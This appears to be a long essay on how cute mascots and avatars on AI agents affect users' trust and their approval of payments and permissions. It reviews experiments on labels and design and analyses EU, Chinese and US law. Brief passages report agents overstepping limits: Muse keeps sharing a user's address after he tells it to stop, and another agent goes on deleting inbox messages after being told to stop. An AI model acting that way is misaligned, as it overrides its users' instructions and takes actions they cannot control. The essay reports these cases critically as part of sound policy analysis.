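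The more wrongful design can therefore be the less dangerous one. A company that secretly uses lookalike avatars, even if they have no effect, has behaved worse than one whose users happily choose a frog avatar and then approve payments they should have refused. But engineers with time to address only one of these problems would protect more people by addressing the second.

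## Labels, safer design and testing

The fifth premise of the argument for concern is that controlling what agents say and do is not enough to counter the effects of their appearance. If a short label or a better permission screen could cancel those effects, companies could keep their mascots and critics would have much less to worry about. Disclosure, which means telling users they are dealing with an AI system, is the cheapest remedy, the most studied, and the one lawmakers have favoured.

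### A doctor labelled as AI

Sartore and Signori, in *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, gave 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message recommending either a mammogram or psychotherapy. The message came from a human professional or from a hyper-realistic avatar of the same person, clearly identified as an AI assistant. The women trusted the avatar less, rating it 5.08 out of 7 compared with 5.73 for the human, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They also rated its message as slightly less accurate. The paper reports that they found the avatar eerier, although its table gives the avatar the lower eeriness score, presumably because the scale was reversed. But their intention to act on the advice, for example by booking an appointment, averaged 4.82 with the avatar and 4.72 with the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

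Sartore and Signori conclude that being open about the use of an avatar has no adverse effect on people's behaviour. Their experiment can't show this, because every avatar was labelled and there was no unlabelled version of the same avatar for comparison. They also suggest that full disclosure may explain why their avatar did as well as a human when the avatar in Wang, Wu and Ni's cancer-screening experiment did not. But the avatar videos in that experiment also carried an AI notice.

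A difference that is not statistically significant is weak evidence of no difference, because the data are compatible with other values as well as zero. In this experiment, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 points in the human's favour to 0.47 in the avatar's, so a large penalty for the avatar is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

The average may also hide opposite effects. The gap between avatar and human differed by roughly 0.7 points across the two subjects (p = 0.03), so the avatar probably did somewhat better than the human on one and somewhat worse on the other. The paper doesn't give the four averages that would show on which subject the avatar did better.

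### Other tests of labels

The dental experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a label, because Benadof and colleagues showed each avatar both with and without a notice that AI had generated the video. They report that disclosure made people less willing to return to the same dentist, but that finding compares the labelled avatars with a real woman. For the realistic avatar, willingness was 6.32 without the label and 6.17 with it. For the animated one, it was 5.97 without the label and 6.16 with it. The likelihood of following the instructions differed in the same directions by similar amounts. None of these differences is clearly distinguishable from chance, so the experiment does not show that the label itself discouraged people.

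Two experiments with AI-generated videos, *From AI labels to trust* and *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, found that a label made videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or on people's intention to adopt what they had seen.

The best evidence of a label having little effect comes from a study of a text chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 people in the UK talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided before the experiment that a difference of less than 3.7 points would be too small to matter, and their data ruled out anything larger. Their result therefore supports the conclusion that the label made practically no difference,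 a conclusion that Sartore and Signori's result does not support.

Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions to persuade people and conceal that aim. The equivalent for a mascot would be a caption admitting that it is meant to increase approvals. Nobody seems to have tested such a caption, and a company might not write it honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the disclosure could become less effective as people get used to it.

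*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that told people they were in the right about a personal dispute. A label saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on the 2,610 participants. Warnings that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably make them less sure they were right. The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests, because these stronger warnings may have reduced certainty by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, with intervals extending to about 0.2. Those estimates are not much smaller than some of the effects on trust.

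### Why a true label may not change behaviour

One explanation is that people already know they are talking to an AI without being told by a label. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one. Someone who opens Muse or Dots also knows they are talking to an AI.

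This can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, only 31% of people who saw an unlabelled political message thought AI had written it, compared with 94.6% of those who saw an AI label. The label changed many people's beliefs about who wrote the messages, but it didn't detectably make the messages less persuasive. An argument for a policy may be equally good whoever wrote it, so learning that AI wrote it gives readers little reason to reject it.

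Labels have more effect when the origin of something affects whether it is true. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of an official admitting to a bribe. On a scale from −3 to 3, belief in his guilt averaged 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with a warning that the video was fake, and −0.29 among people who couldn't hear the confession. The warning removed more than half of the video's influence, but many people who believed the warning still relied on the video. Some may have treated the confession as part of a fictional story they had been asked to judge. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations.

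An agent's permission request, like an argument and unlike a video of a confession, has to be judged mainly on its content. Knowing that the agent is AI doesn't tell its user whether a particular email should go to a particular person. On a health chatbot, the label "No doctor has checked these answers" would probably be more useful than "This is AI", because people might act on the mistaken belief that a doctor has checked them.

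Labels may also fail to change how users feel. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) imagine an AI system with an expressive face and a label reading "I am not sentient". A user might believe the label and still feel that the system has feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings lowered trust but did not change how understood and cared for people felt, which fits this account. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) adds that the brain has dedicated systems for perceiving faces, and a label has to compete with them. Most of the experiments on labels used text or artworks, so they may overstate how well a label works next to a face.

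### A plain default and an optional character

A company could give every user a plain interface by default and let those who want a character turn one on, so that no one is influenced by a face they didn't choose.

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) recommend something similar in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit. They describe 37 dark patterns that chatbots could use, including "Cuteness of Companions", an idea from Lacey and Caudwell's work on home robots. They suggest offering a version without social and emotional layers, possibly as the default, and letting users change how cute a chatbot looks. They also advise companies not to mention a user's bond with a chatbot when selling an upgrade.

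The CDT taxonomy can help find problems but doesn't measure them. Joshi and colleagues compiled it from earlier research and describe the effects on users as hypothetical. Their examples of cuteness are glamorous, sexualised companions rather than furry mascots.

The evidence is better for another pattern in the taxonomy, "Bad Defaults", because people tend to keep the setting they start with. If the plain version were the default, far fewer people would therefore see a character, and some of those who missed it would have enjoyed it. Characters are already optional in Dots, whereas Muse starts with Jolly.

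Giving AI agents a plain appearance by default and letting users choose a character addresses the manipulation concern better than the safety concern, because the users who choose a character could be the ones it affects most.

### Looks that fit the agent

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that an AI system's design should prompt emotions that fit what the system is, mainly whether it can feel and whether it matters morally for its own sake. A simple tool "overshoots" if its cute interface arouses deep empathy. If a future system could suffer, giving it a bland text box would "undershoot", because users might delete it without hesitation. A plain interface can therefore mislead users, although it is more likely to be honest for a program that feels nothing.

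They make an exception for fiction and play. People can cry over a film character, or mourn an AI companion in the same spirit, as long as their ordinary attitudes return afterwards. By that standard, a user can enjoy Jolly but should not hesitate to disconnect it for fear of hurting it.

The proposal is harder to apply to reliability than to feelings. An agent may be good at booking restaurants and bad at judging which files are confidential, so a single face can't match its reliability at both. Its reliability can also change suddenly when the company updates the model. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that designers who know people will overreact to humanlike features should tone those features down. A company could likewise tone down a character that made users too trusting, but only if it had measured the effect.

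A narrower rule, that an agent's appearance should not imply anything false, would be more practical. It applies most clearly to professional dress. In experiments by Ozono, Ashrafi and their colleagues, people rated avatars dressed as doctors as more competent or were more willing to take their advice. An AI label would not correct this, because users can know that an avatar is artificial and still believe that a doctor has endorsed its advice. A company could reserve the white coat for advice that a doctor has checked, and name the doctor. The evidence shows that the coat affects people's judgement, but not that removing it would make them check advice more carefully.

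### Neutral screens for payments and permissions

An agent could keep its character for conversation but show a neutral screen whenever it asks for money or access. Users would then not see a likeable face when their attention matters most. No experiment seems to have tested this design, but little would be lost, because the character could return as soon as the user had decided.

But removing the character would not by itself make a permission screen work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what participants had asked for. Some participants approved each action themselves, some left the review to an AI model, and others set rules in advance to allow, ask about or never permit four kinds of action,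 such as spending money.

Participants who set rules let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 40% for those who decided on each action individually. The rule-setting group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The prompts described each action without recommending approval, and Yan's account mentions no mascot. Users could still approve many overreaching actions on such a screen after a company removed its mascot.

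The rest of the screen has to be neutral too. Joshi and colleagues describe a ChatGPT reminder to take a break in which "keep chatting" was a large black button and the option to leave was small text reading "This was helpful". A permission screen with no face could steer people in the same way. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, which probably do more harm than an on-screen mascot.

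### Showing what an agent is doing and undoing it

Animation can inform users if it reflects what the agent is doing. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often understood agents mainly through what they could see. A character that moves only while the agent is working, as OpenAI says its animated cues do, would help users understand the agent, and the words "reading your email" would help more. The study didn't test animations, and people who don't work with software might interpret them differently. The software that carries out the agent's actions should control the animation, so that a character can't appear to sleep while the agent is sending messages.

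The practitioners also cared about being able to undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. Making permissions easy to revoke would limit the damage from choices like Matt Robb's "Allow Always", whatever caused the mistake. The agent could list its standing permissions on one page, each with an off switch, and remind users of any unused for a month.

The switch has to work even if the agent ignores its user, as Muse did when Robb told it to stop sharing his address. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A separate program should therefore enforce the user's choice.

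Revocation and clear permission screens would be useful even if appearance didn't matter, so companies have good reason to introduce them first. But both depend on users noticing that something is wrong, and a likeable character could make that less likely. The fifth premise is therefore hard to accept or dismiss without measuring what users do.

### A test before release

Yan's experiment is a good template. A developer could randomly give some users the agent with its character and others the same agent with a plain interface, keeping the model, wording, name and voice identical. A third group could see the character everywhere except on permission screens, which would test whether hiding it there helps.

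During ordinary use, the agent would occasionally ask to do something its user should refuse, such as sending a bank statement to the wrong person. If the user approved, the system would record the mistake but not carry out the action. Participants would have to agree beforehand to receive some bad requests, without knowing which ones. These requests should be rare, because users who hardly ever see a bad one may stop looking. In Yan's simulated day, by contrast, more than a third of the actions were overreaches.

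The developer would record three things:

- **Wrong approvals:** the share of planted bad requests that users accept.
- **Needless refusals:** the share of sound requests that users reject.
- **Data shared:** which services users connect, whether they grant standing permissions, and what sensitive facts they volunteer.

Together, the first two would show whether the character improves or worsens calibration. The developer should publish them separately for payments, messages and calendar entries, because the harm from a mistake differs so much among them.

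The developer should also repeat the measurements after, say, four and eight weeks, because the agent's charm may wear off and users may grow more attached to it. Some people will stop using the agent, and if more of them leave the plain version, the remaining groups will no longer be comparable. The developer should therefore report how many people left each group and why.

A company whose app has had seven million downloads can easily find enough volunteers for this test. Suppose users of the plain version approve 20% of the bad requests, each person sees ten of them, and each person's decisions are moderately correlated (0.3). About 400 people in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. Showing that the character is close to harmless would take more people. If it made no difference, the developer would need about 1,100 in each group for an 80% chance of ruling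 out a rise of three percentage points.

Neither the academic research on agents nor the press coverage of Muse and Dots appears to describe a test of this kind published by a developer. Companies may have run something similar privately, since they routinely compare versions of their products, but a comparison that counted only total approvals would not answer the question.

### What users would lose

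Removing characters could make agents harder to use for some people. Benadof and colleagues cite research in which videos and animated figures helped patients understand medical instructions, while printed instructions often didn't work for people with limited health literacy. But their own animated avatar did worst among participants with less education, the group it might be expected to help. Developers should test a character with the people it is supposed to help before citing those people as a reason to keep it.

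Enjoying an agent's appearance is also a benefit, and a user who likes a raspberry in a beret doesn't need to justify it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo note that liberal societies let adults take many risks for pleasure, and they suggest that clear labels may be enough for adults even where they wouldn't be for children. A plain default would preserve most of this enjoyment, since users could still choose another appearance in the settings.

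Distinct characters also help people tell agents apart. If every request appeared on the same grey screen, a user might approve a payment by the wrong agent, so a neutral screen should still show each agent's name and its own colour or symbol.

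## What the law requires

No law in China, the European Union or the United States appears to require a company to remove its agent's mascot from permission screens or test the mascot's effects before release. Lawmakers wrote the closest rules for other problems, such as chatbots that pass for people, AI companions that users struggle to leave, and copies of real faces. Those rules may still apply to a furry mascot, depending on what triggers them.

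### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending law that postponed other parts of the Act left this date unchanged. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial. FEDIL's *AI Act update* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

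Article 50 hardly affects Jolly, because anyone who opens Muse knows it is an AI, and Jolly, a furry egg, is harder to mistake for a person than a realistic face is. A business that put Google's Live Avatar on its website would have more reason to add a notice that the avatar is an AI.

The article could matter more to people an agent contacts on its user's behalf. Usman, the buyer who went to Matt Robb's building, thought Robb had written Muse's messages. If the sale had taken place in the EU, Meta would probably have had to make Muse identify itself, because an ordinary Marketplace message doesn't make it obvious that software wrote it. California's bot law, in force since 2019, also covers sales, but only when someone uses a bot intending to mislead the other person about its artificial identity. Robb didn't intend to mislead Usman, since he assumed that Meta would mark the messages.

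China has one relevant set of rules in force and another in draft. The Interim Measures on humanlike interactive AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to provide sustained emotional interaction. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and remind them about the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must also use a pop-up or something equally prominent to remind them that the content is AI-generated.

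The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft Measures on digital virtual humans on 3 April 2026. The draft would require the words "digital human" to stay on screen beside the figure throughout the service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. CGTN reports that the draft covers customer service and education, which the Interim Measures leave out unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. The draft therefore comes closer than the other rules to regulating the appearance of an ordinary work agent.

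China's draft rules on digital virtual humans cover only figures "simulating human appearance", as translated in CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). A cartoon office worker would presumably qualify, since the lawyer Huang Chunlin lists cartoon characters as a type of digital human in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*. A blue cloud like Kicker probably would not. Jolly is a borderline case because it has human features on the body of a yeti or an egg. Regulators would have to decide how human a mascot must look before it needs a label, and a company could avoid the label by making its mascot look slightly less human.

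The draft does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert then listed the regulator as processing the comments. On 5 August, in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026), Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, was still calling for the draft's early adoption. On 1 December, Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the regulator, published *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026), which describes digital humans as a new phenomenon. It lists many of China's internet rules, but none on digital humans. This is only weak evidence that the draft had not become law, because the list also leaves out the Interim Measures, which had been in force for more than four months.

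Even if China adopts the draft, the experiments on AI labels give little reason to expect the words "digital human" to change what users approve.

### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain AI practices. It has applied since February 2025, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* dates the formal start of enforcement to August 2026. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

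Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator has to establish all of these elements.

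Two hypothetical products for adults show how demanding the test is. One is a shopping agent with a furry mascot, which its maker kept because users approved more purchases when it was present. Some of them buy things they would otherwise have refused, at an average cost of €30. The other is an animated companion, similar to Ani, that awards affection points for daily conversations, unlocks outfits after long streaks and sends messages when its user stays away. Some users talk to it for five hours a night and spend hundreds of euros a month.

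| What a regulator must show | Cute shopping agent | Companion that rewards affection |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful, because a mascot resembles ordinary advertising | Probably, because the rewards exist to bring users back |
| Appreciable impairment of people's ability to make an informed decision | Probably not, because users still see the item and its price | Possibly, for users who can no longer control their use |
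| Decisions people would not otherwise have taken | Yes, according to the company's own test | Probably, but only a comparison without rewards would show it |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Probably not | Possibly, for the heaviest users |
| Likely result | Allowed | Uncertain |

The mascot's visibility would not be a complete defence for the shopping agent, because the Act's preamble says a technique can be covered even if people are aware of it, if they can't control or resist it. But the preamble also protects common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising that complies with other laws, and companies have used likeable characters to sell things for more than a century. The company's test weakens the commercial-practice defence because it shows the company knew the mascot increased purchases.

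The wording of Article 5 is also a problem, because it concerns an AI system that "deploys" a technique, and the system arguably does not deploy a drawing that a designer has placed beside a chat window. An agent that chooses its own avatar, as Victoria Song's did, fits the wording better.

The hardest part of a case against the shopping agent would be proving significant harm. The preamble describes this as sufficiently important damage to people's health or finances, and an unwanted €30 purchase does not meet that description. But Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to a group, and if 100,000 users each lost €30, the total would be €3 million. A regulator could argue that this is significant, though the text does not explain how to add up small losses. If the agent could move a user's savings, significant harm would be much easier to show, but the regulator would still have to prove that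 a mascot had impaired the user's judgement.

For the companion, it is difficult to prove what caused the harm. Someone who talks to it for five hours a night may have been desperately lonely before downloading it. The company would also point out that everyone understands a streak, just as they understand a coffee shop's loyalty card. A regulator would need evidence that users had tried to cut down and failed, or that removing the rewards reduced harmful use.

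Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Under this provision, the regulator does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. But loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, so the provision would probably not protect a lonely 45-year-old with a good job and no disability.

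If the companion accepted 14-year-olds, the case against it would be much stronger. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 5 give the example of a game that uses AI to create personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage children to play compulsively. Giving outfits in return for affection works in a similar way, although rewards tied to a fixed number of days are more predictable.

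China's Interim Measures have a lower threshold for harm because they do not require the damage to be significant. Article 8 prohibits using psychological manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful rights and interests. An unwanted €30 purchase might therefore be enough, but only if the agent provided sustained emotional interaction. The fines are also much smaller. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which applies only when a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. The authorities can also make a company stop offering the service, which would worry a large company more than the fine.

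### Can a mascot be a claim about safety?

The main US federal law on the subject is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if what it misleads them about is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

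Pictures can mislead people, just as words can. In 1970 the FTC took action against Campbell Soup over advertisements in which marbles at the bottom of a bowl pushed the vegetables to the surface, making the soup seem to contain more of them. But a photograph of soup gives people a fairly definite idea of what is in the can. It is less clear what factual belief Jolly's cheeks would give them. If people conclude only that Muse is friendly, the FTC would have trouble proving that false. It would have a better case if they concluded that Muse could not share their address without asking.

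A survey could establish what people conclude from the mascot. Suppose researchers show 1,000 people a sign-up page with Jolly on it and another 1,000 the same page without Jolly, then ask whether the agent could ever give out a user's address without checking first. If 35% of the people who saw Jolly say it could not, compared with 20% of the others, the mascot has misled about 15% of those who saw it. If the figures are 22% and 20%, the difference is too small to justify bringing a case.

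In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that Firestone's advertisements for "the safe tire" had misled buyers into thinking that every tyre was free of defects. The court said such a finding would be hard to overturn if the advertisement had misled even 10% or 15% of the public. The survey would also test Justin Joseph's prediction that a cute character can make an agent seem safe. But Firestone had used the word "safe", and no well-known case treats a cartoon's friendly expression by itself as a safety claim.

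A white coat is closer to a factual claim, because it suggests that a doctor endorses the advice. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from using terms, letters or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. The "Dr." before the names of Ashrafi and colleagues' avatars would be an obvious problem under that law, but it is less clear that their medical clothing would be, since a coat is not a term, letter or phrase. The FTC's general rule against deception is not limited to wording. In 2024 the agency took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed like a human lawyer.

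The FTC could build a better case on Muse's permission screen than on its mascot. A button labelled "Allow Always" that doesn't mention bargaining or home addresses leaves out information that would affect many people's choice. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million to settle FTC allegations that confusing buttons had led players to make unwanted purchases.

The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair without identifying a false claim. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 1997 it used this approach against R.J. Reynolds, accusing the company of causing serious harm to children through advertisements featuring its cartoon mascot, Joe Camel. The agency dropped the case in 1999, after a settlement between tobacco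 companies and the states had banned cartoons from cigarette advertising. The harm from smoking was beyond serious dispute by then, but nobody has yet shown that a mascot increases the harm from an AI agent.

### Emotional dependence

China's Interim Measures go furthest in regulating companions like Ani. Providers may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. An affection score that rises with daily use is hard to reconcile with these rules, especially if company documents describe it as a way to keep people talking. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them from leaving. A mascot that pleaded with users not to log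 out would probably break this rule.

The scope of the measures is less clear than their prohibitions. They exclude a work assistant only if it does not involve sustained emotional interaction. Someone who asks an agent to book a train and then talks to it every evening about a divorce is using a work assistant as a companion. The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that the key concepts need better definitions. They also criticise the measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and want the law to consider people's mental condition. That change would help the lonely 45-year-old who falls outside the EU's list. Latham & Watkins think the measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China, such as Meta and OpenAI.

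California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early version of the bill would also have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed, so the final law places few limits on affection scores and outfits.

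New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, applies to systems that remember users, ask them unprompted questions about their emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must remind users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, even when this is obvious. They must also have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Connecticut has also passed an AI companion law.

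Muse might fall under California's law, SB 243, but not New York's. New York excludes systems that companies design and market primarily to improve efficiency, and Meta presents Muse as a productivity assistant. California excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical assistance. Muse may not qualify for that exclusion, because it has engaged in sexual roleplay with at least one user. Even if SB 243 applies, it does not restrict Jolly's appearance.

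### Faces that belong to someone

Rules on likenesses are stricter, and they apply to work agents as well as companions. In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that bar anyone from using AI to create or distribute a recognisable replica of a person without that person's consent. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that victims can also ask for an injunction when waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair. This protection applies whether or not China adopts the draft on digital humans.

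The AI Act mainly requires disclosure. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a realistic but false image, recording or video of an existing person must disclose that it is artificial. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also prohibited AI systems designed to generate intimate images of people without their consent. This prohibition could affect AI companions made to look like a real person. In the United States, protection varies by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, has covered AI imitations of people's voices since 2024.

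These laws protect the person whose face a company copies more than the person who sees the copy. For example, a rule requiring relatives' permission would not have helped the elderly woman who thought she was talking to her son, because her family had ordered the likeness.

China's draft could do more for users whose agent secretly resembles them. Article 7, as Huang describes it, requires anyone who uses sensitive personal information to model a digital human to obtain separate consent and properly explain what they are doing. A company that blended a user's face into an avatar would therefore have to tell the user, and the resemblance would no longer be a hidden influence. But a company that guessed from a user's purchases which face they would trust might not use any facial data, so the consent rule might not apply.

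### Children

China's Interim Measures prohibit providers from offering minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for other humanlike emotional services, and parents must be able to block particular characters and limit spending. Tech Jack Solutions, citing the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the draft on digital humans would also ban virtual intimate relationships for minors.

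In the EU, the most specific rules for children are still proposals. The European Parliament has called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). In July 2026 an expert panel recommended that children under 13 have no unsupervised access to companions and that companies be required to show their services are safe for minors (MLex, *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says*, 2026). Shortly before the KIDS Act was proposed in September, a senior Commission official said the planned child-safety measure could cover addictive design, account settings and recommender systems (Brandstätter, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*, 2026). A rule on addictive design could affect streaks and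 affection scores without mentioning faces.

If a chatbot operator knows that a user is a minor, California's SB 243 requires the operator to remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the minor.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), an older US privacy law, is more relevant to Jolly. It generally requires online services directed to children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13. The FTC's rules list the use of animated characters among the factors for deciding whether a service is directed to children. Meta's decision to limit Muse to adults suggests that Muse is not, and one furry character would probably not outweigh that. But if many children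 were using Muse, Jolly could count as evidence against Meta.

### The gap for work agents

An adult who uses Muse to answer email and pay bills gets little protection from these specific rules. Jolly is obviously artificial and copies nobody's face, so the laws on disclosure and likenesses barely affect it. Most companion laws exclude ordinary work assistants, and Article 5 of the AI Act applies only if there is significant harm. A company can reduce its legal duties by replacing a realistic human avatar with a cute animal, although nobody has shown that the animal influences what users approve any less.

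General consumer law still applies. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A regulator does not have to prove significant harm, so the shopping agent could be lawful under Article 5 of the AI Act and still break this directive. But the regulator would have to show that the mascot appreciably impaired consumers' ability to make an informed decision, which would be as hard as it is under the AI Act.

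Privacy law deals with some of the consequences. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be specific and informed, and a company must by default collect only the data it needs for each purpose. A vague "Allow Always" button might not meet these requirements, regardless of how the mascot looks. But companies don't always rely on consent, and Meta could argue that Muse has to read a user's email to provide the service the user asked for.

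### Why a new rule might help

The best argument for a new rule is that the law regulates companions more closely than work agents, even though work agents can do more damage than most companions. A companion may take up someone's evenings, but an agent with access to an inbox and a payment card can send a contract to a competitor or empty an account. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that emotional influence matters mainly in products sold for emotional support, but a user who has named a work agent and chosen its clothes may be influenced in the same way.

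Existing payment law may not protect a user who approves a foolish purchase because an AI agent seemed trustworthy. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a charge generally counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual or apparent authority. Courts have yet to settle how this applies to software agents, but the bank could reasonably reply that the user had approved the purchase.

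Small losses also rarely lead to lawsuits, because few people would hire a lawyer over a €30 purchase or suspect that a mascot had contributed to it. Only the company can compare thousands of approvals with and without the mascot.

Lawmakers could therefore require a safety assessment for agents that make payments or read private messages, including a test of whether the agent's character makes users approve more bad requests. They would not have to define cuteness, because the test would work equally well for cartoon and photorealistic characters. China already requires a similar assessment from providers of humanlike emotional services, before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It covers matters such as user numbers, time spent, complaints and the handling of emergencies, but not appearance.

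### Why existing law might be enough

Opponents of a new rule can point out that nobody has shown cute faces make users grant agents more dangerous permissions. Most experiments on appearance found small effects, and wording usually mattered more. A law aimed at mascots might lead a company to remove its mascot and work on more persuasive messages instead, which could leave users worse off.

New rules can also duplicate old ones. China's draft would prohibit using digital humans for false promotion or improper inducement to buy, but existing Chinese law already prohibits this, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. CTILS warns that applying identical duties to companies of every size could hold back small and medium-sized ones. For example, a three-person start-up might drop its mascot because it can't afford to test it on thousands of people, as Meta can.

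Regulators have also used general laws against AI companions. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million under the GDPR, partly because the company had no effective way to check users' ages. Consumer law would likewise apply to a mascot if there were evidence that it misled people.

That evidence is the weak point in the argument, since companies have no reason to publish a test that makes their mascot look bad. But the FTC can order companies to hand over information without first accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It could send similar orders asking Meta and OpenAI whether they have compared what users approve with and without a character, and what they found. Legislatures should see the answers before writing a law about mascots.
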